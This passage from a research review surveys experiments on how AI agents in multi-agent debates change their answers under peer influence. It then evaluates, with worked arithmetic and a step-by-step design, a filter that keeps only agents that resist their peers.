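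But the effect on the models' confidence was small. One expert's verdict should raise the probability of an option from 50 to 55 per cent, and giving that verdict a weight of 1.55 raises the probability to 58 per cent. When the experts and the private evidence balanced exactly, the models' average confidence in the option their own evidence favoured was 46 per cent instead of 50. Each level of reliability was also presented in a different story, so the legal wording could explain some of the difference.

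*Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, by Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, tests a rule much like the one Madirolas and de Polavieja used for people. Groups of 12 and 23 agents, all running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, tried to identify a film from descriptive tags. In each of 15 rounds, every agent updated its probabilities after seeing a new tag, then revised them after seeing its neighbours'. The rule predicts that the second step produces an equally weighted geometric mean of the agent's own probabilities and its neighbours', rescaled to add up to 1.

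Suppose there are only two films and an agent gives one of them a 90 per cent chance, while its two neighbours are undecided. The agent's odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1 (the cube root of 9), or a 68 per cent chance. On the log-odds scale, the agent has moved two-thirds of the way to its neighbours.

The agents' beliefs, averaged over ten runs, stayed close to these predictions, and different agents followed the rule about equally well. In the Zurich data, by contrast, the weights peaked at 0 and 1. If every agent with the same number of neighbours moves by the same share, there are no resisters to identify. But the averaging could hide single runs in which an agent did not move, and these agents exchanged explicit probabilities instead of arguments.

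### Plausible alternatives and the way the prompt presents them

An agent is more likely to adopt a peer's answer if it already considers that answer likely. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to each option of a multiple-choice question, then told it that a peer had chosen one of them. The model changed its answer 48 per cent of the time when the peer chose the model's second choice, and 29 per cent of the time when the peer chose the option the model considered least likely. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern.

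Agents that were less confident in their own answer also changed it more often. Cho and colleagues measured the other influence, "perceived confidence" in the peer, as the probability that the agent itself had given to the peer's answer. The peer expressed no confidence in this test. When the peer gave a plausible answer, the agent's own second choice, accuracy on factual questions fell from 49 to 45 per cent.

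Models released in 2026 behave similarly. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it normally used. It then answered a multiple-choice version, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

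With ten participants, the models chose the participants' word more often than they otherwise would, by 49 percentage points if they regularly used the word themselves and by 30 points if they had never used it but it was close in meaning to their favourite. There was no increase for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models regularly used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several words could reasonably fill most of the blanks, so these changes are not necessarily mistakes, but they show that the newest models still follow peers when they have no strong preference.

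A model also tends to favour an answer because it has already chosen it, according to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). When the prompt hid the initial answer and gave opposing advice, the model changed its mind up to 85 per cent of the time. It tended to keep its choice only when its initial confidence was above a certain level.

Cho and colleagues found that the way a prompt presents peers' answers also affects how often GPT-4o-mini changes its own. When the prompt gave totals, such as "4 agents think the answer is A", the model rarely changed its answer if more peers agreed with it than disagreed. When the prompt listed the same answers one by one, this balance had less effect. The model generally changed its answer more often when the peers who disagreed were listed first, although the information was identical. Adding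 reasons to the peers' answers raised the rate of change on factual questions from about 21 to 30 per cent.

Cho and colleagues then combined these details in groups of five agents answering 500 difficult questions.

| What the agents saw | Agents that changed their answer | Groups unanimous on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with graduate degrees, reasons given, opponents listed first | 63% | 29% |
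| Random order and format | 55% | 18% |
| Random order and format, plus "Please be stubborn" | 55% | 18% |
| Peers with high school diplomas, no reasons, supporters listed first | 36% | 16% |

Telling agents to be stubborn had no effect on these questions, while changing the presentation had a large effect. The most persuasive presentation also produced more correct answers than any other, probably because the reasons contained useful information.

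Stated certainty affects models and people differently. People often defer to whoever sounds most certain, according to research that Cho and colleagues cite. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed 23 open-weight models peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On general-knowledge questions, the models switched from a right answer to the peers' answer 22.8 per cent of the time when the peers just stated it, and 18.6 per cent when the peers said they were certain. When the peers gave a one-line reason, the rate was 24.9 per cent.

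### Who is said to be speaking

Like people, AI agents follow advice more when it comes from experts, even when the expertise is only a label. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions after telling them that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The answer they were given was right half the time, whichever source it was attributed to.

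On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the same wrong answer as nine experts 36.5 per cent of the time, and the same wrong answer as nine other language models 16.0 per cent of the time. Because the models got 10 to 12 per cent of these questions wrong without any advice, the experts misled them on about one question in four, and the other language models on about one in 20. Friends had about as much influence as the other language models.

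When a human expert and a language model disagreed and the agent changed its mind, it sided with the expert 81 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the task. When a friend and a language model disagreed, it sided with the friend 28 to 40 per cent of the time. In the experiment with lawyers and doctors, the prompt described human and AI advisers as equally experienced and equally reliable, and agents gave almost equal weight to both. The label "expert" therefore probably matters more than whether the adviser is human.

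In a debate, the prompt usually labels each answer as the agent's own or a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested debates without these labels. They extended their earlier tally model, in which an agent adds one tally for every answer it sees. In the new version, the agent adds wₛ tallies for its own answer and wₚ for its peer's.

Suppose an agent has three tallies for its own answer and two for its peer's. If both weights are 1, the totals become four and three, and the agent keeps its answer with probability 4/7, or 57 per cent. If the peer's answer has a weight of 3 instead, but the agent's initial belief and the arguments stay the same, the totals become four and five, and the probability falls to 4/9, or 44 per cent.

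Choi and colleagues ran groups of five copies of one model, with each agent reading one peer. They then removed the labels, so that an agent could no longer tell its own answer from the other. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, agents had favoured the peer's answer more with labels than without. The change was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions:

| When an agent and its peer disagreed | With labels | Without labels |
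|---|---|---|
| The agent adopted the peer's answer | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| The agent kept its own answer | 19.2% | 48.8% |

Without labels, copies of one model should on average choose their own and their peer's answers about equally often, and these agents did. Removing the labels also made them better at telling good corrections from bad ones. On the same questions, they abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64 per cent less often but corrected their own mistakes only 15 per cent less often. All five models tested were small or medium-sized (7 to 32 billion parameters).

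### Speaking at once or in turn

Some models change their answers much less often than others, but the ranking can depend on who speaks when. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. There were no correct answers.

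When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude and 0.6 per cent of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent of debates.

When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the one that followed most. Claude and GPT-4.1 gave the same first verdict in 66 per cent of cases when they answered separately. This rose to nearly 90 per cent when GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before answering, and fell to 40 per cent when Claude answered second. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

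Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate inertia from conformity. Inertia is the factor by which an AI model's odds of giving a verdict change if it gave the same verdict in the previous round. Conformity within a round is the factor by which those odds change for each time the verdict has already been given in that round.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|
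| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

GPT-4.1 was the least likely to revise a verdict it had already given, and the most likely to copy a peer's verdict before giving its own. When the prompt asked the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often, but GPT-4.1 still did so least often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen call these models outdated and warn that newer ones, which reason before answering, may behave differently.

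A model's steadiness also depends on the task. Among the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the steadiest on both sets of multiple-choice questions. But on factual questions without answer options, it abandoned 63 per cent of its correct answers when the group unanimously gave a wrong one.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

If wrong peers are more persuasive than right ones, an agent that resists its peers will usually be right to do so. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the influence of right and wrong peers. Four small models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In some conditions, all six peers gave the right answer or all gave the same wrong one. In the mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

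| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed, mixed peers | Wrong answers fixed, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

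Models abandoned right answers 47 points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when their peers were mixed, but they corrected wrong answers only 19 points more often when their peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the mixed condition already favours the right answer. Switching from mixed peers to unanimously right ones adds three votes for the right answer, while switching to unanimously wrong ones removes three votes for the right answer and adds five for one wrong answer. If we compare only the unanimous conditions, the gap shrinks to about 11 points (62.9 against 51.5 per cent), and Qwen is slightly easier to correct than to mislead. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, and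 that the peers in their experiment gave no reasons that could have helped it.

Some right answers are also easy to overturn because they were lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses made up about 12 per cent of their models' right answers on general-knowledge questions and up to 57 per cent on difficult science questions. They therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when a single peer disagreed. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models still abandoned 14.7 per cent of these right answers on general knowledge and 34.4 per cent on science.

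Making agents more resistant to their peers doesn't necessarily make them better at recognising mistakes. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested asks a model to reflect. On general knowledge, it raised the share of right answers the model kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections it accepted by 15.3 points. The other methods that demanded an immediate answer had the same trade-off. Asking models to work through the question after reading their peers' answers raised both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, but only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer.

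In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning reduced how often models abandoned a right answer when their peers all gave the same wrong one, from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but the models also corrected fewer of their own wrong answers. One likely reason this result differs is that the models had also reasoned before seeing their peers' answers. That reasoning stayed in the conversation, and models that had argued for a wrong answer often kept following their own argument. Agents in an ordinary debate also reason before they see any peer answers.

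### Group size, unanimity and difficulty

The closest comparison with human conformity uses tasks based on the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people matched the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave 12 open-weight models similar tasks with lines, colours and dots. They used only images that a model judged correctly with near certainty on its own.

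| Influence | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| More peers giving a wrong answer | Errors level off at 30–40% after three or four peers | In most models, errors keep rising, in some to nearly 100% |
| Peers who give the right answer | A single ally greatly reduces conformity | One right answer in five greatly reduces it, and an even split nearly removes it |
| Harder tasks | More conformity | More conformity |
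| Knowing that others will see the answer | More conformity | More conformity in most models |

A few of the larger models levelled off as people do, and so did the 2026 models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested, whose average shift barely changed between five and ten participants. The 2026 models also almost never followed peers to a word with a very different meaning, whereas the models in the visual tasks gave up answers they had been almost certain of. The tasks are too different to tell whether newer models are more resistant to peer influence. Bellina and colleagues also required a single letter as the answer, which left no room for reasoning.

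Bellina and colleagues found that, after accounting for difficulty, a model was not consistently less likely to follow its peers when it was more confident. This seems to contradict Cho and colleagues, who found that less confident agents changed their answers more. But Bellina and colleagues had excluded every image a model was unsure about, so they could only compare high confidence with higher confidence.

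### What an unchanged answer can mean

A person who keeps an estimate after seeing the group's may do so because of private knowledge. An AI agent may too, since agents hold on to answers they give a high probability. But an agent can also keep its answer by chance. Suppose a model chooses its peers' word in 20 of 100 runs when alone and in 69 after reading the answers of ten participants, which is the average increase for words it regularly uses. In the other 31 runs, the same model chooses something else in response to the same question. Some resisters in a clone group may therefore differ from the followers only by chance, while others may have reasoned better on that run. A single revision isn't enough to tell which.

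The way peers' answers are presented changes how many agents count as resisters. In the groups of five, 37 per cent of agents kept their answers under the most persuasive presentation and 64 per cent under the least persuasive. This does little harm to the filter if every agent sees the same format, because the same agents may still be the hardest to move. Varying the order of the answers between agents does more harm, because an agent may then keep its answer only because its prompt listed agreeing answers first. A similar problem arises when one agent is told that the answers come from "experts" and another that they come from "other models".

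An agent that knows which answer is its own may keep it to stay consistent or drop it to defer to its peers. If the answers aren't labeled as its own or a peer's, the agent has to choose between them on their content, so keeping its own is better evidence that it finds that answer more convincing. However, without labels, copies of one model will keep their own answers about half the time even if none of them knows more than the others.

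In a group of different models, a filter that keeps the agents most resistant to their peers may simply select one model. If GPT-4.1 debated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and all three answered at once, the filter would keep GPT-4.1's verdict almost every time, whether or not it was better informed. If the models took turns and GPT-4.1 spoke last, its first verdict would often be copied from an earlier speaker. It would rarely change that verdict afterward, so the filter would treat the copied answer as a resister's initial answer.

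## Are the AI agents that resist their peers more often right?

In the most detailed experiment so far, the answers that AI agents kept were right more often than the answers they gave up. Much of the difference arose because agents with a right answer usually had more peers who agreed with them, and so less reason to change. A majority vote already counts that agreement, so leaving out the agents that follow most can improve on the vote only if resisters are also more accurate than followers who had equal support.

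### What five copies of GPT-4o did

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions to a clone group of five agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents disagreed on 1,048 of the questions. On 1,040 of these, every agent answered again under three conditions, starting each time from its initial answer. In the no-peer control, it simply reconsidered the question. In the second condition, it also saw its four peers' initial answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well. This gives 5,200 cases, each consisting of one agent on one question.

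In the no-peer control, agents reconsidered alone and changed their answers in 37.0 per cent of cases, so counting every change as a sign of peer influence would be badly misleading. In the other 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. When it saw its peers' answers, it adopted one of them in 960 of those cases (29.3 per cent). The change was harmful in 295 cases, beneficial in 349, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316.

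Hao and colleagues do not report how often each kind of agent had been right at first, but the shares follow from their counts:

| What the agent did | Cases | Right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without seeing any peers | 1,923 | 452 (23.5%) |
| Kept its answer alone, then adopted a peer's | 960 | 295 (30.7%) |
| Neither | 2,317 | 1,171 (50.5%) |
| All cases | 5,200 | 1,918 (36.9%) |

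Agents that resisted their peers were more often right here. Those that neither wavered alone nor followed a peer had been right about half the time, while followers had been right less than a third of the time.

Resisters come out ahead whenever wrong agents give way more often than right ones. If a is the share of agents that are right at first, k the share of right agents that follow a peer, and m the share of wrong agents that do, then

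share right among resisters = a(1 − k) / [a(1 − k) + (1 − a)(1 − m)]

When k equals m, the formula gives a, so an agent's resistance is no evidence that it is right. Among the agents that had been stable alone, a was 44.7 per cent, k was 20.1 per cent and m was 36.7 per cent, which gives the 50.5 per cent in the table.

The human version of the filter has no such control. Without it, agents adopted a peer's answer in 2,141 of the 5,200 cases, and their first answers had been right in 23.4 per cent of these. In the other 3,059 cases, their first answers had been right 46.3 per cent of the time. Adding the control raises the accuracy of the agents that resisted by about four points but leaves fewer of them.

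Agents that resist their peers' arguments are slightly more likely to be right than agents that resist answers given without reasoning. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer until it read its peers' reasoning, then adopted one of theirs. Its initial answer was right in 34.1 per cent of these cases. In the remaining 1,830 cases, the initial answer was right 54.9 per cent of the time, and nearly all of these agents kept their answer under every condition.

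These results don't show that a vote among resisters would beat a vote among everyone. The plain vote on initial answers was right on 76.2 per cent of all 4,900 questions, which implies it was right on about 42 per cent of those that divided the group. The resisters' 50.5 per cent can't be compared with that 42 per cent, because questions on which four agents agree usually contribute more resisters than questions on which the agents are evenly split. Nobody appears to have calculated the result of a vote among the resisters alone.

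Some models also change their answers much more often than others. In the no-peer control on the same question set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 11.9 per cent of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74.1 per cent. Qwen3-Plus changed less often, in 47.8 per cent of cases, after seeing its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues suggest that these answers may have steadied a model that is very unstable when asked to reconsider. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 per cent when asked to reconsider.

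### Agents in the majority have less reason to change

Suppose five agents answer A, A, A, B and B, and B is right. Each A agent has two peers who disagree with it, while each B agent has three, so the B agents face more pressure to switch. If only one B agent gives way, leaving it out removes a right answer. The initial vote was three to two for A, but among the agents that resisted it is three to one.

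If A is right instead, the same change removes a wrong answer. Right answers are popular more often than wrong ones, so resisters can be more accurate on average even if the filter only counts the majority's votes a second time.

GPT-4o agents abandoned right answers much less often when peers shared them. Right agents that had been stable alone adopted a wrong peer's answer 68.4 per cent of the time when they had no ally, and 6.3 per cent when they had three. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents in debates between different models also abandoned right answers less often as more peers agreed with them, although the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks.

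In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested groups of agents, most of which mixed different models, on logic puzzles where each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. Agents that began in a right majority ended up right more than 97 per cent of the time. In a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4 per cent of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its groups, only 3.6 per cent. Most agents in a wrong majority therefore resist their peers too.

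Agents in the minority were also better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the initial answer, which would make some agents resist their peers with or without a good reason.

Hao and colleagues tested how much factors other than the split of opinion affect whether an agent gives way to its peers. They took the agents that were right and stable alone, and trained a statistical model to predict which of them would give way. They report the model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen agent that gave way above one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.79 using only the pattern of peers' answers, but 0.48 using confidence and other features that ignore the peers. Whether a right agent held on depended on how the others had voted, and its confidence added almost nothing to the prediction.

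### Resisters and followers with equal support

Separating resistance from popularity requires comparing agents with the same number of allies. Hao and colleagues did this for right agents and for wrong agents that had at least one right peer, again counting only those that were stable alone. In another 891 stable cases, no agent in the group was right, so selecting among the initial answers could not have helped.

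| Peers with the same answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer, seeing answers only | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer, seeing answers only | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer, seeing reasoning too | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer, seeing reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
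| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The figures for wrong agents exclude those that switched to a different wrong answer, so they understate how often wrong agents followed a peer. This doesn't affect the bottom row, where three peers shared the agent's answer and the other peer was right, so the agent had no other wrong answer to adopt.

The bottom row is therefore the fairest comparison. When agents had three allies and one opponent and saw only answers, wrong agents gave way three times as often as right ones. So GPT-4o's resistance gives some information about accuracy that the vote count doesn't. But few agents in this row gave way, and leaving them out raises the share of right answers only from 74.0 to 76.7 per cent.

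Over all four rows, 20.1 per cent of the right agents and at least 37.9 per cent of the wrong ones followed a peer after seeing only answers. With the same mix of support in both groups, the figures would have been 24.4 and at least 33.1 per cent. This reduces the gap from about 18 points to about 9 (confidence interval 4 to 13), so roughly half of the original gap came from differences in support.

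In the same counts, 61.4 per cent of these agents were right at first, and leaving out the ones known to have followed a peer raises that to 67.2 per cent. If the filter had left the mix of support unchanged, the figure would have been 63.6 per cent. The last two figures would be somewhat higher if one could also leave out the wrong agents that moved to another wrong answer. This is a rough estimate, but most of the improvement seems to come from favouring popular answers, which the vote does anyway.

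The filter matters most when the right answer is in the minority, because the vote then fails. In the table, only four of the 98 agents that had the right answer and no ally kept that answer after reading their peers' reasoning, so a filter would have discarded the other 94.

In the earlier split of three agents for A against two for B, suppose B is right. At the table's rates for agents that saw answers only, 58 per cent of the B agents and 66 per cent of the A agents would keep their answers. That leaves an average of 1.2 votes for B and 2.0 for A, so B's share falls from 40 to 37 per cent, or to 31 per cent when the peers also give their reasoning. If A is right, A's share rises from 60 to at least 69 per cent when agents see answers only. The filter strengthens the majority in both cases, but more when the majority is right. These are rough averages, because each row of the table pools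 groups that split in different ways, and the filter could still favour the minority in a single group.

The experiment may also have missed part of the link between resisting peers and being right. The prompt for the second answer included the agent's earlier letter but not its reasoning. Two agents that had both chosen A therefore received almost the same prompt, and if only one of them gave way, the likely causes are chance and small differences in how the prompt listed the peers. The rates in the table measure how readily GPT-4o abandons a given kind of answer, and are little guide to what one particular copy had worked out. In an ordinary debate, an agent can still see its own reasoning, and a copy that reasoned well might resist because of it.

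### Telling likely followers to hold firm

Hao and colleagues also tried to reduce peer adoption directly. They scored all 5,200 cases by how likely the agent was to adopt a peer's answer, using only information a developer would have after the first round, such as the agent's confidence and the number of peers that agreed with it. For the top fifth, they repeated the condition with peers' answers and told the agent to change its answer only if it could find a concrete reason why its own was wrong and another was better, not merely because others had chosen differently.

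The instruction reduced good and bad changes of answer alike. Among the agents that received it, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1 points, and moves from one wrong answer to another by 5.5 points. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which was not a detectable effect (confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0). The scores identified agents that would follow a peer well, with an AUC of 0.80. A second model, trained specifically to find harmful adoption, had an AUC of only 0.66.

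In a separate test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select agents that gave correct, stable answers when working alone. They then gave the instruction to the 20 per cent of these agents most likely to give way to their peers, and that group's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 57.1 per cent. A developer who already knew which agents were right would not need to do this.

The result counts against the filter less than it might seem to. An agent that obeys the instruction votes for its initial answer, whereas the filter removes that answer from the vote. Removing it usually helps, because followers' initial answers were right less than a third of the time. Prompting also spoils the signal the filter needs, because an agent's resistance is not evidence of knowledge when its prompt told it to resist.

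The filter loses whatever agents learn in the second round. Accuracy among the 960 followers rose from 30.7 per cent before they adopted a peer's answer to 36.4 per cent afterwards. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2 per cent of the time on initial answers and 77.4 per cent after agents reconsidered alone. It was also right 77.4 per cent of the time after agents read their peers' reasoning, which used 57 per cent more tokens than reconsidering alone. A filter that uses only initial answers therefore has to improve accuracy by more than a percentage point to match asking every agent twice.

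### Stubborn, confident and competent agents

Bause and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model separately to each question in their five-round deliberations to estimate how stubborn each agent was and how much weight its initial view had in the group's final view. Within a group, the stubborn agents became the most influential.

Competence here means the probability an agent initially gave to the right answer, and confidence means how strongly its probabilities were concentrated on few options. As in the GPT-4o experiment, agents that agreed with the majority held on to their views more often. But more confident agents were also more stubborn, both among those that agreed with the majority and among those that did not, so a view's popularity is not the only source of stubbornness.

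However, one of the correlations linking stubbornness to accuracy was weaker in groups built on GPT-5.4 Mini. Confident agents tended to be more competent, and stubbornness was closely related to influence, but competence and influence were less closely related.

Deliberation gave stubborn agents the most weight, so its results give some indication of how much a soft version of the filter can achieve. When the agents had no special roles, deliberation beat the average of their initial probabilities by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points on exam questions, depending on the model. On a test of social bias and a test of common sense, the difference was between −1.0 and +1.0 points. The margins of error overlap in every case. Some of the gain may come from good arguments, which would persuade a group even if none of its members were stubborn.

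Comparing stubbornness across models is even riskier. Agents built on Qwen2.5-14B were less confident than those built on the other two models, but they were also less likely to switch to the majority's answer when they disagreed with it. If the filter selects only one model from a mixed group, it could therefore pick the least confident one.

High confidence also doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), single models answered a question and then faced a challenge to their answer. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers to which it had given at least 90 per cent probability, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8 per cent. A filter that removes agents for yielding would have dropped these right answers.

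### Does keeping an answer show conviction?

The filter treats a change of answer as a sign that the agent had little reason for its first one. But an agent may go along with its peers while still working out the right answer internally. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for this in four open-weight models, using questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for instance, a model has to get from the building to Spain, then to Madrid. The agent first answered correctly. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again, with nobody in the conversation having mentioned Spain.

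Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity at the moment of the second answer, using a tool that ranks the words the model is close to producing. They checked how much more often the original intermediate step (Spain) appeared among the top 100 than an unrelated control. In agents that had just given the peers' wrong answer, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, but only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

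Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it. But in an exploratory test on the two Qwen models, pushing the internal activity towards the original step brought back the original answer in 41 per cent of trials for the smaller model and 19 per cent for the larger one, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they pushed it towards an unrelated step. This did not work on Gemma or Llama. At least some of the Qwen agents that gave way could still use their earlier knowledge, but a filter would treat them as if they had started with little.

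Resistance also depended heavily on whether the agent could see its own earlier answer. Ni and Zou repeated the experiment on the same questions with that answer hidden:

| Model | Gave the peers' wrong answer, own earlier answer visible | Gave the peers' wrong answer, own earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

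Every agent had first answered the question correctly, so these differences can't reflect differences in knowledge. Most of Qwen3.5-4B's apparent firmness came from seeing its own earlier answer. When that answer was hidden, agents that gave in to their peers still represented the original step in all four models, including Llama, so they could work it out again from the question.

Ni and Zou found that counting agents' internal preferences instead of their stated answers did not make the vote more accurate for any model they tested. They used free debates among three copies of each model, and took the candidate answer that ranked highest in an agent's internal activity as its internal preference. After one round of exchange, a vote on these preferences was right 69 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while a vote on the stated answers was right 71 to 81 per cent of the time.

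An agent that keeps its answer may not have weighed its peers' objections. In the interruption test by Batra and colleagues, agents that kept their answers had usually settled on them before writing any new reasoning. When interrupted at that point, they already gave the same answer 97 to 99 per cent of the time. The same was true when they had seen nothing from their peers.

However, how much a model's belief moves under challenge partly reflects how stable the belief was. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of statements that a model considers equally probable but holds with different degrees of stability. Across 12 models and three subjects, the less stable belief moved more under repeated challenge in 30 of the 36 combinations. The confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 of them, so the link is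 consistent in direction but often weak.

An unchanged answer can also hide a partial retreat. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models debate 50 opinion questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Agents ended with the option they had started with in more than nine out of ten comparisons. Even when Qian secretly told one agent to oppose its partner, the partner changed its option in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent in the ordinary debates.

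Part of this firmness came simply from having stated an answer. Before its first turn in a debate, Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9 per cent when the prompt contained only the question, and 93.0 per cent when the prompt also included the model's own answer and the opening of the debate.

Qian then asked each model to rate its agreement with its own earlier written position after reading either a peer's argument or neutral filler text. When the peer had pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, still rated its position "completely agree" in 44 of 52. The filter would class both models as resisters, although Qwen's agreement with its own position had weakened somewhat and Inkling's had barely changed.

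Qian's results cannot show which of the two models deserved more weight, because opinion questions have no right answers. They do suggest that a choice between fixed options is too coarse a measure of resistance.

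## How would the filter be built for AI agents, and do other rules do the job better?

A developer would have to adapt the resistance filter that Madirolas and de Polavieja used on people before using it on AI agents. Their version treats every move towards the group as influence, but AI agents often change their answers without seeing any peers, and they give way more easily when few peers agree with them. Their version also sets its threshold with significance tests, which have little power in a group of five or ten agents.

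### The steps

A version for AI agents could work like this:

1. Each agent answers alone. If all the answers are the same, the program returns that answer and stops.
2. The program asks each agent again, showing it only the question and its own initial answer and reasoning. This is the no-peer control.
3. In a separate conversation that starts from the same point, the program also shows each agent its peers' initial answers and asks again.
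4. For each agent, the program subtracts the change in step 2 from the change in step 3.
5. It compares the result with what is usual for agents that had equal support from their peers.
6. It keeps the agents whose result falls below a threshold that the developer fixed on other questions.
7. It combines the initial answers of these agents.
8. If fewer than three agents remain, or their vote is tied, it combines the initial answers of the whole group instead.

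The control removes a large source of error. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues, more than half of the agents that changed their answer after seeing their peers' answers also changed it in the control, though not always to the same answer.

The prompts in steps 2 and 3 should use the same wording and include the agent's own reasoning. Without that reasoning, copies of a model that chose the same answer would differ only by chance.

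A developer can set the threshold without knowing any right answers, for example by choosing the value that keeps a third of the agents on a set of old questions. Choosing it afterwards, on the questions being scored, would make lucky selections look like real improvements.

### Measuring resistance in numerical estimates

For numbers, the program can extend the formula for social weight:

excess weight = (y₂ − y₀) / (m − y₁)

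Here y₁ is the log of the agent's initial estimate, y₀ the log of its estimate when asked again alone, y₂ the log of its estimate after seeing its peers, and m the average of the peers' log estimates. Suppose an agent first estimates 400 and its peers' geometric mean is 100. It estimates 320 when asked again alone and 200 after seeing its peers. Its social weight is 0.5 because it moved half the log distance to the peers' mean, but it moved 0.16 of that distance when asked again alone, so its excess weight is 0.34.

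The subtraction protects agents whose estimates drift without any influence from their peers. In the earlier example, three accurate agents drift towards a biased majority in this way. A filter based on plain social weight could drop them and return −1. Their excess weight is 0, so the new version keeps every agent and returns −0.75.

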